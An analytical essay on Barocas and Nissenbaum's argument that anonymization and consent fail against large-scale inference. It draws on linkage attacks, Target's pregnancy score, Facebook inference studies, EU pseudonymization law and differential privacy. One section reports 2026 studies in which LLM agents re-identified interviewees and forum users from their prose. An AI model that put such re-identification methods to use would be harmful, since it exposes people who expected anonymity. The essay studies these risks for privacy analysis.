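# Barocas and Nissenbaum on Big Data, Anonymity and Consent

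## The two standard protections and the case against them

*Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), a book chapter on data ethics by Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, examines the two measures that companies, researchers and governments most often take to protect the people whose data they hold. Anonymization removes or alters data so that nobody can tie a record to a particular person. Notice and consent means telling people how an organisation will use their data and treating their agreement as permission. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that even if both measures worked perfectly, neither would protect people against large-scale inference, which uses patterns learned from data to estimate facts that a person never disclosed.

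Barocas and Nissenbaum were both at New York University when they wrote the chapter. Nissenbaum had published her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, as a book in 2010, and Barocas was completing a dissertation on data mining and discrimination. Their chapter came out in July 2014 in *Privacy, Big Data, and the Public Good*, a Cambridge University Press volume that Nissenbaum edited with Julia Lane, Victoria Stodden and Stefan Bender. That November they published a short version, *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The open-access press punctum books reprinted the full chapter in its *Book of Anonymity* in 2021.

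The two full printings are worded differently in places. In the opening of the 2014 version, Barocas and Nissenbaum write that the benefits of big data conflict with values such as privacy and fairness, and that many people look to anonymity and consent to escape "the need to actually resolve these conflicts one way or the other". In the reprint, they call the two measures "panaceas" that promised a way to "have it all". They use "big data" to mean looking to data for knowledge and basing decisions on what the data yield, a way of thinking more than any particular technology.

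### How the pair became standard

Barocas and Nissenbaum trace the pairing to a 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which an advisory committee wrote for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The committee heard over 100 witnesses and concluded that computers were making it much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems. It proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice resting on five principles:

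- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to stop an organisation from turning information it obtained for one purpose to another purpose without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct or amend a record about themselves.
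- Organisations must make sure that data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

These became known as the Fair Information Practice Principles. According to Gellman's *Fair Information Practices* (2025), many national privacy laws are still based on them.

In the original scheme, an organisation needed consent only for uses outside "the stated purposes of the system as reasonably understood by the individual". The Code defined the data it covered as data that "can be associated with identifiable individuals", so truly anonymous records fell outside it.

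The committee also wrote separate rules for systems that serve only statistics and research. In the short version of their paper, Barocas and Nissenbaum slightly misdescribe these as rules for records "not identifiable with specific individuals". In the report's sixth chapter, *Special Problems of Statistical-Reporting and Research Systems*, the committee wrote that many such files did identify people, which it had not expected. The committee distinguished systems by their use. An administrative system exists to make decisions about a person, while a statistical one is not meant to affect any individual directly, so the committee saw no need to let people inspect their own statistical records. This distinction suits Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument better than the one they attribute to the committee. Judged by use alone, a company that uses nameless records to decide how to treat people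 is running an administrative system. The committee also named one of the dangers, "statistical stereotyping", which means assuming that a member of a high-risk group will behave as the statistics predict for the group.

In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, issued a list of eight fair information practice principles, including limits on what anyone may collect. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, found that by the 1990s and 2000s lawmakers had reduced a broad mixture of substantive and procedural principles to narrow, legalistic ones such as notice and choice. Procedural principles concern whether the data holder took the right steps, while substantive ones concern whether the practice itself is justified. Katherine Strandburg, a contributor to the volume that Lane and colleagues edited, explains that so many different private firms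 now held personal data that substantive rules were hard to write, expensive to police and controversial. Regulators hoped that informed customers would discipline the market instead.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, disagrees with Cate about the starting point and regards the 1973 Code as already largely procedural. The text of the report supports her view, since the committee conceded that its idea of privacy gave no basis for deciding in advance "which data should or may be recorded and used".

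Anonymization and consent both caught on for understandable reasons. If no record identifies a person, nobody's privacy seems to be at stake, so anonymization appears to take data outside privacy rules, and analysts who don't need names lose nothing. Consent fits the popular idea that privacy is control over information about oneself, and it treats people as adults who can choose their own risks. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, adds that notice and consent also appeal because they resemble a free market, in which personal information is part of the price of a service and an informed buyer decides whether the price is right.

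### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, defines privacy as the flow of information in line with the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. She rejects the idea of privacy as control. Under her definition, information can pass between many people and still be private. A full statement of a norm specifies five parameters: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the constraint under which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle.

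Nissenbaum's medical example compares a physician who consults a specialist with one who sells patient information to a marketing company. The parameters show where the two flows part:

| Parameter | Consulting a specialist | Selling to a marketer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Physician | Physician |
| Recipient | Specialist | Marketing company |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
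| Transmission principle | In confidence, as treatment requires | For payment |

Patients expect the consultation and would be shocked by the sale, although the same physician passes on the same fact about the same person.

Consent is one of the transmission principles in the bottom row of the table. In the reprint, Barocas and Nissenbaum call control over one's own information "merely one in an indefinitely large class of transmission principles". Others include confidentiality and legal compulsion. Tax authorities, for example, require people to report their earnings whether they agree or not, and on this theory nobody loses any privacy, because the flow is appropriate. Consent also isn't enough to make a flow appropriate, since the flow may still damage the purposes of the context.

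A new practice that breaks an existing norm is not automatically wrong either, since norms change and some of them should. Under the theory, one judges the new flow by whether it serves people's interests, general moral and political values, and the purposes of the context better or worse than the old one did. In medicine, those purposes would include curing disease. So Barocas and Nissenbaum can ask whether anonymity and consent protect what a norm was protecting when a practice breaks it. Defenders of the two measures seldom raise this question.

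### The familiar failures

Critics had long pointed out that removing names from a dataset often fails to hide the people in it, because the remaining details can be as distinctive as a name. In a linkage attack, someone matches the anonymized records against a second dataset that contains names. The best-known case concerns William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records were in an insurance dataset stripped of direct identifiers. Latanya Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes how a public voter list narrowed the search. Six voters in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of the six were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Of the 54,805 voters on the list, 12% had a unique birth date, and 69% had a unique combination of birth date and five-digit ZIP code.

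Barth-Jones (2012) questions the case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, writing that Sweeney's match was "purportedly achieved" with the voter list. A voter list omits residents who never registered, so a man who is unique on the list may not be unique in the city. This omission casts more doubt on the certainty of the match than on the method.

A differencing attack works even on a database that never releases individual records. Suppose a hospital answers queries only with counts. An attacker asks how many patients have diabetes and gets 212, then asks how many patients other than 47-year-old male dentists have diabetes and gets 211. If the attacker knows that the hospital has only one such dentist as a patient, the difference reveals that he has diabetes.

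Computer scientists responded with formal standards. Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which requires each person's record in a release to be indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 other people in it, based on the details an outsider could match. The data holder achieves this by making the data less specific, such as by replacing birth dates with birth years and cutting ZIP codes to three digits. If k is 5, an attacker who knows Weld's details finds at least five candidate records and cannot tell which is his. But if all of these records list the same illness, the attacker still learns his illness, because k-anonymity doesn't prevent inferences about people from the group they belong to.

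Consent has just as many problems, starting with the fact that hardly anyone reads privacy policies. Many reformers want shorter ones, in the style of nutrition labels. Nissenbaum thinks this is futile because of what she calls the transparency paradox. She argues that, except in rare cases, a notice can't be both clearly written and faithful to the practice it describes. In online advertising, for example, data passes through a chain of networks and contractors whose members keep changing. Most readers couldn't understand a notice that described every flow and exception, but a notice short enough to understand would leave out details they need to make a sensible decision, such as who the business partners are and what they have promised.

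Later uses of the data make the problem worse. In the reprint, Barocas and Nissenbaum imagine an electricity company that installs smart meters. The company can explain that it will monitor usage in fine detail, look for patterns across customers, allocate resources accordingly and advise households on saving energy. Customers can meaningfully consent to that. The company then tries to work out how many people live at each address, which appliances they own, and when they work, sleep and go on holiday. It adds weather data and buys more data from third parties. An honest notice would have had to warn customers that nobody could know in advance what the company might discover, and Barocas and Nissenbaum doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to that.

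### From difficult to irrelevant

Most people who accept these criticisms conclude that engineers and regulators should develop stronger mathematics for anonymity and better-designed notices for consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum applaud the effort but think it is misdirected. In the short version, they write of anonymity and consent that "even if they were achievable, they would be ineffective against the novel threats" that big data poses. In the reprint, they describe the challenge as one "not of practical difficulty but of irrelevance".

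Barocas and Nissenbaum assume from the outset that anonymity can be guaranteed, so a cryptographic breakthrough would not refute them. The editors of the original volume seem to have missed this. In their introduction, Lane and colleagues summarise the chapter as showing that anonymity is "largely impossible to guarantee" as datasets become linked, which is the older objection that anonymity is hard to achieve. Barocas and Nissenbaum also assume, for the sake of argument, a perfect notice that foresees every later use of the data, though the smart-meter case suggests that no such notice is possible.

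Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anonymity and consent are worth having for what they protect. Anonymity keeps others from reaching a person, whether to contact, sanction or hold them to account, and consent lets people decide what others may learn about them and do with it.
2. An institution can recognize a person and treat them differently without knowing their name, by attaching a detailed record to a pseudonym, a lasting label such as an advertising ID.
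3. When some people disclose a fact about themselves, an institution can learn which easily observed traits go with it, and then infer the same fact about people who disclosed nothing.
4. So keeping names out of the data need not shield anyone from the treatment that anonymity was supposed to prevent (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. And a person's refusal of consent, however well informed, need not keep the fact from the institution (from 1 and 3).
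6. If a protection makes no difference to what happens to a person, an institution cannot justify what happens by pointing out that it observed the protection.
7. Therefore someone has to judge the practices themselves, by moral and political principles and by the purposes of the context in which they occur.

The argument depends heavily on how well institutions can infer hidden traits and how few disclosures they need. These are empirical questions, and the argument weakens wherever inference is poor. The meaning of "perfect" anonymity is also loose. The nameless records in step 2 still carry a pseudonym, so they are not anonymous by the standards of computer science. Barocas and Nissenbaum concede this in a footnote to the short version, adding that the technical standard "is not our concern here". The claim that even ideal anonymization would fail therefore depends far more on inference,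 in step 3, than on advertising IDs.

Barocas and Nissenbaum call anonymity and consent "largely irrelevant" only against these particular threats. They keep a role for both measures, with consent recast as a limited waiver of particular rights, but object to relying on them alone for protection.

Barocas and Nissenbaum expect two groups to welcome their argument for the wrong reasons. One is enthusiasts for big data, who may take it as proof that privacy has become too restrictive and must give way. Barocas and Nissenbaum reply that this conflict comes from defining privacy as secrecy or control. If privacy means stopping the flow of information, it conflicts with every useful analysis, but under contextual integrity, only inappropriate flows violate privacy.

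The other group is much closer to Barocas and Nissenbaum. It shares their worries about discrimination, stereotyping and narrowed life chances, but would give up on privacy and regulate harmful uses directly. Cate, for example, also wants substantive limits instead of endless notices, though he would aim them at specific harms. Barocas and Nissenbaum reply that unfair treatment has different origins, and that it may need a different remedy when it begins with an inappropriate flow of information. One employer might turn away an applicant because she is visibly pregnant, and another because it bought a prediction of her pregnancy from a shop. A ban on discrimination covers both employers but leaves the shop free to keep selling predictions. The reply is fair, though it takes up only a couple of sentences in the chapter. It gives a reason to regulate flows as well as uses, but does not show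 how often the flow is the real source of the harm.

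## Anonymity: treating people differently without knowing their names

In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum ask what anonymity is for before judging whether it still works. They prefer an answer Nissenbaum gave in 1999 to the usual one, that an anonymous person has no name attached to what they do. In *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, she argued that people value anonymity because it makes them hard to reach. The danger, which she called reachability, is that someone could turn up at their door, phone them, threaten them with sanctions or hold them to account.

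Being anonymous usually prevents a person from being reached, but knowing someone's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching them. A famous dissident who has fled abroad may still be largely out of the police's reach. A company that can send notifications to a phone can reach the phone's owner without knowing their name.

### A shopper without a name

Suppose Dana has diabetes and has told only her doctor. She got her supermarket loyalty card without giving her name, so the supermarket's database lists her purchases under a card number.

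The supermarket can truthfully say that it doesn't know who Dana is. Companies often call a label like her card number an "anonymous identifier", a phrase that Barocas and Nissenbaum consider an oxymoron. The phrase means only that the label isn't a name or another everyday identifier. The supermarket can still tell Dana apart from every other customer and recognize her next week. If it notices that she buys the same coffee whatever the price, it can stop giving her coffee coupons and keep giving them to her neighbours.

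Names worry people because institutions use them to match records. A retailer, for example, can give a data broker a customer's name and ZIP code and get back a profile. But institutions can match records using any unique label. The US government issued Social Security numbers to run its own welfare programmes, and other institutions adopted them because they were unique and people already knew them by heart. The number became sensitive because so many organisations filed their records under it. Similarly, if Dana's supermarket and her gym both collect the advertising ID on her phone, they can combine what they know about her.

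The second argument is about how much a record without a name can contain. Barocas and Nissenbaum quote the communication scholar Joseph Turow, who asked of a company that holds 100 data points on him and treats him accordingly, "what's the difference if they know my name or not?" They take the industry's answer from a 2013 *Computerworld* article: "The beauty of what we do is we don't know who you are." The speaker meant to reassure people but conceded Turow's point. After two years, Dana's record might show her diet, her budget, the size of her household and the hours she works. Adding her name wouldn't help a supermarket decide which offers to show her.

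Turow asks only about how the company itself treats him, and he is right about that. A name makes much more difference to outsiders. With it, Dana's employer or a former partner could find her record, and others could link the record to her outside the shop.

Inference goes further, because it can supply a fact that isn't in Dana's record. Someone could discover her diabetes by obtaining an anonymized hospital file and working out which record is hers, as in the linkage attack on Governor Weld, but the supermarket has an easier way. Some customers have told its pharmacy that they have diabetes, so it compares their shopping with everyone else's, finds purchases that tend to go with the illness, and looks for the same purchases in Dana's record. It might then stop showing her advertisements for its cheapest life insurance. It could do this even if the hospital had anonymized its files perfectly.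 Anonymity also doesn't help a customer without diabetes whose shopping happens to fit the pattern.

The available safeguards work very differently against the three practices:

| Safeguard | Recognizing Dana by her card number | Treating her according to her full record | Estimating that she has diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping her name off the record | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Giving her a new, unconnected card number at every visit | Stops it | Stops it | Weakens the estimate |
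| Perfectly anonymizing the hospital's files | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Banning shops from estimating customers' illnesses | No effect | Leaves other uses of the record alone | Stops it, if regulators can enforce the ban |

Assigning Dana a new number at every visit comes closest to anonymity in the computer scientist's sense, and it prevents both practices that depend on a pseudonym. It helps less against inference, because the till still records what is in the basket and can print or withhold a coupon based on it before Dana leaves. How much a single basket reveals is an empirical question, and for many traits it may be very little.

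### Re-identifying people from their writing

The older objection, that anonymity is hard to achieve, has since become much stronger. Linkage attacks used to require structured data or a patient investigator. Studies published in 2026 found that large language models with web search can often identify who wrote or spoke a passage of ordinary prose.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A model produced matches with a "very high" confidence rating for seven of the 24, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which identifies the interviewee because it has only one author,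 while a match to a joint paper narrows the search to its authors. Each attempt cost under 50 cents and took about four minutes.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct, but nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct names. They therefore also built tests with known answers. One used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of these users' posts. The system correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86.

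These users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them easier to identify than most people who write under pseudonyms. Results were much weaker when the system had less information. In one test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film forum and several smaller ones, kept only their opinions of films, and asked the system to match the halves. When they set it to guess only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it matched 2.8% of users. When they lowered that threshold to 90%, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

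Two later studies covered all 1,250 Anthropic interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified matches for 43 of them, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including cases where the search ended with a small group of people, such as a paper's authors.

To measure success more reliably, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people. Human judges could not tell them from real interviews. The best models named the right person in 47–48% of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations rarely prevented identification. In a sample of interviews that models had identified before masking, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3%. The 48% overstates the risk to an ordinary interviewee, because everyone in the synthetic set had a public web page. The 3.4% probably understates it, because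 it counts only matches that the researchers could verify.

All these studies support the weaker of two claims, that anonymity is hard to achieve. They don't test whether achieving it would help people. To test that, researchers would need data that nobody can re-identify, and would have to check whether companies could still use it to treat people differently.

If anything, the harms Li describes are an argument for anonymity. Some of the scientists admitted doubting their technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. An employer or colleague can hold those remarks against a scientist only after learning who made them.

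Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had already agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Barocas and Nissenbaum had written that data holders often respond this way, turning to consent when they cannot achieve anonymity. The consent here is also open to question, because the script for the general workforce interviews promised participants that nobody would personally attribute their answers to them, which may have led them to expect anonymity.

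### What anonymity still protects

A whistleblower, a protester or someone hiding from a stalker could fairly object that the discussion of coupons leaves out why they need anonymity, which is to keep anyone from finding them. Anonymity does that for as long as it lasts. The examples in Nissenbaum's own definition of reachability, such as the knock at the door and the threat of sanctions, fit their situation much better than Dana's.

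Barocas and Nissenbaum stretch the idea when they apply it to companies. They write that holders of large datasets may be able to act on people in "precisely the ways anonymity has long promised to defend against". "Precisely" is too strong. Dana's supermarket can quietly narrow her choices, and Barocas and Nissenbaum reasonably see that as a threat to autonomy and social justice. But the supermarket can't have her arrested as long as it doesn't know who or where she is. Anonymity still protects people well against being found. It does little to stop them being sorted, and that weakness is enough for the chapter's main argument.

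Barocas and Nissenbaum accept that anonymity sometimes affects what happens to a person, but say that even then it does not by itself justify what others do. They rethink consent at some length but never rethink anonymity, so the reader has to work out where anonymity is still worth having.

### Pseudonyms in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A company therefore benefits greatly if its pseudonymous records don't count as personal data. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that using pseudonyms should no longer exempt data from privacy rules. They cite the legal scholars Serge Gutwirth and Paul de Hert, who suggested that if institutions can steer people without identifying them, the law may have to protect data in general, not just personal data.

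The EU's highest court took a different approach in September 2025, in a case involving the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without telling the commenters beforehand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, found that this broke the rules, and the SRB challenged the finding in court.

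The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the pseudonyms effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. The SRB knew who had written them, so it had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court sent the case back to the lower court, which had ruled for the SRB.

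Two months later the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, writing that a definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

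National governments also rejected the new definition. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's existing wording and adds rules on pseudonymization, according to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An explanatory paper from the Council says a new Article 29a would state in the regulation's main text that identifiability depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The article would also require the European Data Protection Board to give an opinion on when pseudonyms effectively stop outsiders from identifying people. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and only then can the two sides negotiate.

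The test in EU law is thus whether a particular holder can identify the person, while Barocas and Nissenbaum are concerned with what the holder does to them. The difference may not matter much for Deloitte, since it was valuing the effects of the bank's resolution and had no evident reason to treat individual commenters differently. It would matter if Dana's supermarket sent her record under a code to an analytics firm, and the firm sent back a score that determined which insurance offers she saw. If the firm had no realistic way to identify her, its copy of the record might fall outside the GDPR.

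The supermarket would find it much harder to escape the GDPR, which lists identification numbers and online identifiers among the things that can make a person identifiable. Its recitals also treat singling someone out as a way of identifying them. The law therefore already covers much of what worries Barocas and Nissenbaum about pseudonyms. It restricts inference less, because a rule linking certain purchases to diabetes describes no particular person. A company can learn that rule from records that are anonymous by any definition and then apply it to Dana.

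## Consent: how disclosures by a few reveal facts about the many

Dana's supermarket could estimate that she has diabetes only because other customers had told its pharmacy about their own illness. Her own silence didn't protect her. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority, because what a few people volunteer can "unlock the same information about the many". The argument has four steps:

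1. Some people disclose a trait, such as pregnancy, to an institution.
2. The trait tends to go with things the institution can observe about everyone, such as what they buy.
3. If the people who disclosed the trait are representative of everyone who has it, the institution can derive a general rule from their data.
4. So a person who refuses to disclose the trait changes little by refusing, because the institution can apply the rule to them anyway.

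Barocas and Nissenbaum suppose here that everyone makes informed, rational choices about their own data, setting aside most critics' objection that people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Those choices still determine what an institution can infer about other people. Once a company has data from enough people to learn the rule behind these inferences, it has little reason to seek consent from more. For everyone else, Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude, "Withholding consent will make no difference to how they are treated!" They support the argument with a news story about the retailer Target and a study of Facebook users.

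### Target's pregnancy score

In 2002 marketers at Target, a US discount chain, asked the statistician Andrew Pole whether he could identify pregnant customers, even those who didn't want the company to know. New parents change their shopping habits, and Target wanted to reach them before competitors learned of the birth from public records.

According to Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, Pole started with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had given their due dates. He studied how their shopping changed as the date approached. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, for example, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole combined about 25 products into a "pregnancy prediction" score, which also gave an estimated due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in Target's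 national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

The method closely matches the four steps, and the women on the registry had no connection to the women on Pole's list. Barocas and Nissenbaum write that the registrants "must have been a tiny proportion" of Target's customers. This is plausible, but Duhigg gives no number.

Neither Target nor Pole appears to have published how often the score was right. Duhigg gives only one probability of pregnancy, 87%, and it is for a fictional shopper whom a Target employee used as an example. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which.

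The story became famous for an anecdote about a man near Minneapolis who complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, and later apologised because she was pregnant. Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak about his work at a conference in 2010, doubts that the score had anything to do with the coupons. In a book excerpt reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, he calls the connection "unsubstantiated". The daughter may have been on the wrong mailing list.

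Even if the score did pick her out, one correct guess doesn't show how many others were wrong. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who built similar systems for retailers, told Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, that such systems have "a huge false positive issue". Duhigg reports that Target placed ads for lawn mowers and wine glasses next to ads for nappies so that pregnant women wouldn't feel spied on. Fung suggests another reason, that Target knew many of the recipients weren't pregnant.

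### The 20% figure

Barocas and Nissenbaum next ask what proportion of people must disclose a trait before someone can identify everyone else who has it. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues found in *You Are Who You Know* (2010) that several attributes could be inferred when as few as 20% of users revealed them, a result Barocas and Nissenbaum call "rather startling".

In 2008, Mislove and colleagues collected Facebook friendship links for two networks at Rice University, one of 1,220 undergraduates and one of 501 graduate students. They gave an algorithm the attributes of some students and had it divide the whole network into clusters of friends. The algorithm then treated students in the same cluster as sharing an attribute. The researchers could check these guesses because they had looked up the students' details in university directories.

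The researchers report that when 20% of undergraduates revealed their residential college or year of entry, the algorithm could infer it for the rest "with over 80% accuracy". The score they plotted measures how closely the clusters matched the true groups, which is not quite the same as the share of students placed correctly. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, the algorithm started with 20% of the members of one college. It found over 80% of the rest, and over 95% of the students it named did belong.

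These results depend on the attribute. Rice assigns undergraduates to one of nine colleges at random, and they live, eat and socialize there, so their friendships reveal their college very well. The algorithm could not infer their major, because students with the same major didn't form clusters.

The researchers also collected 63,731 profiles from the New Orleans area. No attribute was known for every user, so they could not repeat the network-wide test. Instead they examined 7,203 groups of at least 15 people who had listed the same attribute, such as a school or a favourite film. Only 92 groups (1.2%) were clustered tightly enough to be worth testing. Given a quarter of a group's members, the algorithm found about 75% of the rest, but only 35% of the people it named had listed the attribute. The true figure may be higher, since some of the people it named may have had the attribute without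 listing it.

Barocas and Nissenbaum use the Target case to argue that an institution doesn't need to know who is friends with whom, but the 20% figure they then cite comes from a study that depended on that information. The figure therefore does not directly support their claim about strangers, and it isn't a general threshold either.

Other research on social ties extends the finding to people who never joined the network. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used the friendships between a platform's members and the members' email contacts outside it to predict a substantial share of the relationships between non-members. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, concluded that one can in principle profile a person from their social ties even if they avoid the platform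 completely.

Studies that used behaviour instead of friendships provide better evidence about strangers. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a 2022 survey, describes studies that inferred age and gender from the text of 71,000 blogs, and race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. It also covers a study that used models trained on Facebook Likes to predict religion and political views from search queries. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 systematic review, lists seven studies that predicted sexual orientation, including two that used network data and two that used Facebook Likes. Friendship links are therefore often unnecessary, but this doesn't establish how few people need to disclose a trait before it can be inferred in others.

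### A worked example

Suppose a shop has 1,000 pregnant customers on its baby registry and a million customers who haven't registered. Of the registrants, 600 (60%) show a certain buying pattern. The shop finds the same pattern in the records of 35,700 unregistered customers (3.57%), and estimates from public birth statistics that 1% of unregistered customers are pregnant. If pregnant customers show the pattern equally often whether or not they register, the million divide up like this:

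| Unregistered customers | Show the pattern | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Not pregnant | 29,700 | 960,300 | 990,000 |
| Total | 35,700 | 964,300 | 1,000,000 |

An unregistered customer with the pattern has a 0.6 × 0.01 / 0.0357 = 16.8% chance of being pregnant. That is almost 17 times the average, which may be high enough to make mailing a coupon worthwhile. But 83% of the customers the shop flags are not pregnant, and the shop misses 4,000 customers who are.

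Only the 60% figure came from anyone's disclosure. If one registrant with the pattern withdraws her data, the share becomes 599 out of 999, and the estimate for everyone else changes by about 0.01 percentage points. She becomes an unregistered customer with the pattern, so the shop estimates a 16.8% chance that she is pregnant.

Her withdrawal has still achieved something, because the shop used to know that she was pregnant and now has to guess. Barocas and Nissenbaum go too far in writing that refusal makes "no difference" to how people are treated. Refusal makes no difference if the shop sends the same coupons to anyone whose chance of being pregnant is above 10%, but it could matter a great deal if the shop would lose a good customer by guessing wrong.

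The example also shows why the number of people who disclose matters, rather than their proportion. With n registrants, the standard error of the 60% (the typical error due to chance) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). That is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 registrants and 15 points for ten. The estimate of 16.8% would typically be off by 0.4 points with 1,000 registrants and 4.3 points with ten. The number of unregistered customers doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 registrants are as informative about ten million customers as about one million.

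A shop with only ten registrants would find it harder to detect the pattern. If it compares thousands of products, some will seem linked to pregnancy by chance. Harford calls this the multiple-comparisons problem and notes that it gets worse in large datasets, which contain far more possible patterns to test.

More registrants reduce errors due to chance, but don't correct the errors that arise when registrants differ from everyone else. In 1936 the magazine *The Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to a poll on the US presidential election and predicted a comfortable win for Alfred Landon, who lost by 61% to 37%. It had taken its addresses from car registrations and telephone directories, which over-represented prosperous people, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply. George Gallup came much closer with about 3,000 interviews.

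A baby registry could mislead a shop in the same way. Women who are hiding a pregnancy may buy their vitamins elsewhere or pay in cash. If only 30% of pregnant customers outside the registry show the pattern, the true chance that a customer who shows it is pregnant is 8.4%, half the shop's estimate. The rule may therefore be least accurate for the people who most want to keep a secret.

Barocas and Nissenbaum say their claim holds only if the company overcomes this kind of bias, and they cite a proposal to pay people for data according to their attitudes to privacy. A shop that knows its customers' names might not have to pay, since it could check its guesses against public birth records a few months later.

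### The smoking objection

Many computer scientists would deny that the shop has violated anyone's privacy by learning its rule. Cynthia Dwork and nine colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argue this using an imaginary Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Before he was born, medical studies found that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that he smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the studies did not violate his privacy. To think otherwise, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

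Dwork and colleagues were responding to a dispute about the 2020 US census, not to Barocas and Nissenbaum. The Census Bureau planned to protect its published statistics with differential privacy, a method Dwork had helped invent. Kenny and colleagues used the protected data, along with names and addresses, to predict the race of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters. The predictions seemed as accurate as those based on the 2010 census data, and Kenny's team concluded that the method might not protect everyone. Dwork and colleagues replied that it had worked exactly as intended.

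Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Let M be a procedure that adds some randomness to an analysis, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely than leaving it out, and vice versa.

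The shop in the example could meet this standard by adding random noise to its count of 600 registrants. At an ε of 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. An outsider who saw the published count would learn almost nothing about whether a particular registrant showed the pattern. But the estimate for unregistered customers would typically shift from 16.8% by only 0.4 percentage points, so the shop could target them just as before. The method would do more to prevent inference from a very small minority, because noise of that size would obscure a count of six registrants out of ten.

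Barocas and Nissenbaum complain that one person's refusal makes no difference to what an institution can infer. Differential privacy guarantees almost exactly this, and computer scientists count it as a success because you risk very little by contributing your data if the result would be nearly the same without it.

Dwork and colleagues ask whether an analysis exposes the people whose data went into it, while Barocas and Nissenbaum ask how the result affects the people an institution applies it to. Even if a registry is perfectly protected, a shop can use a rule derived from it on a customer who told the shop nothing.

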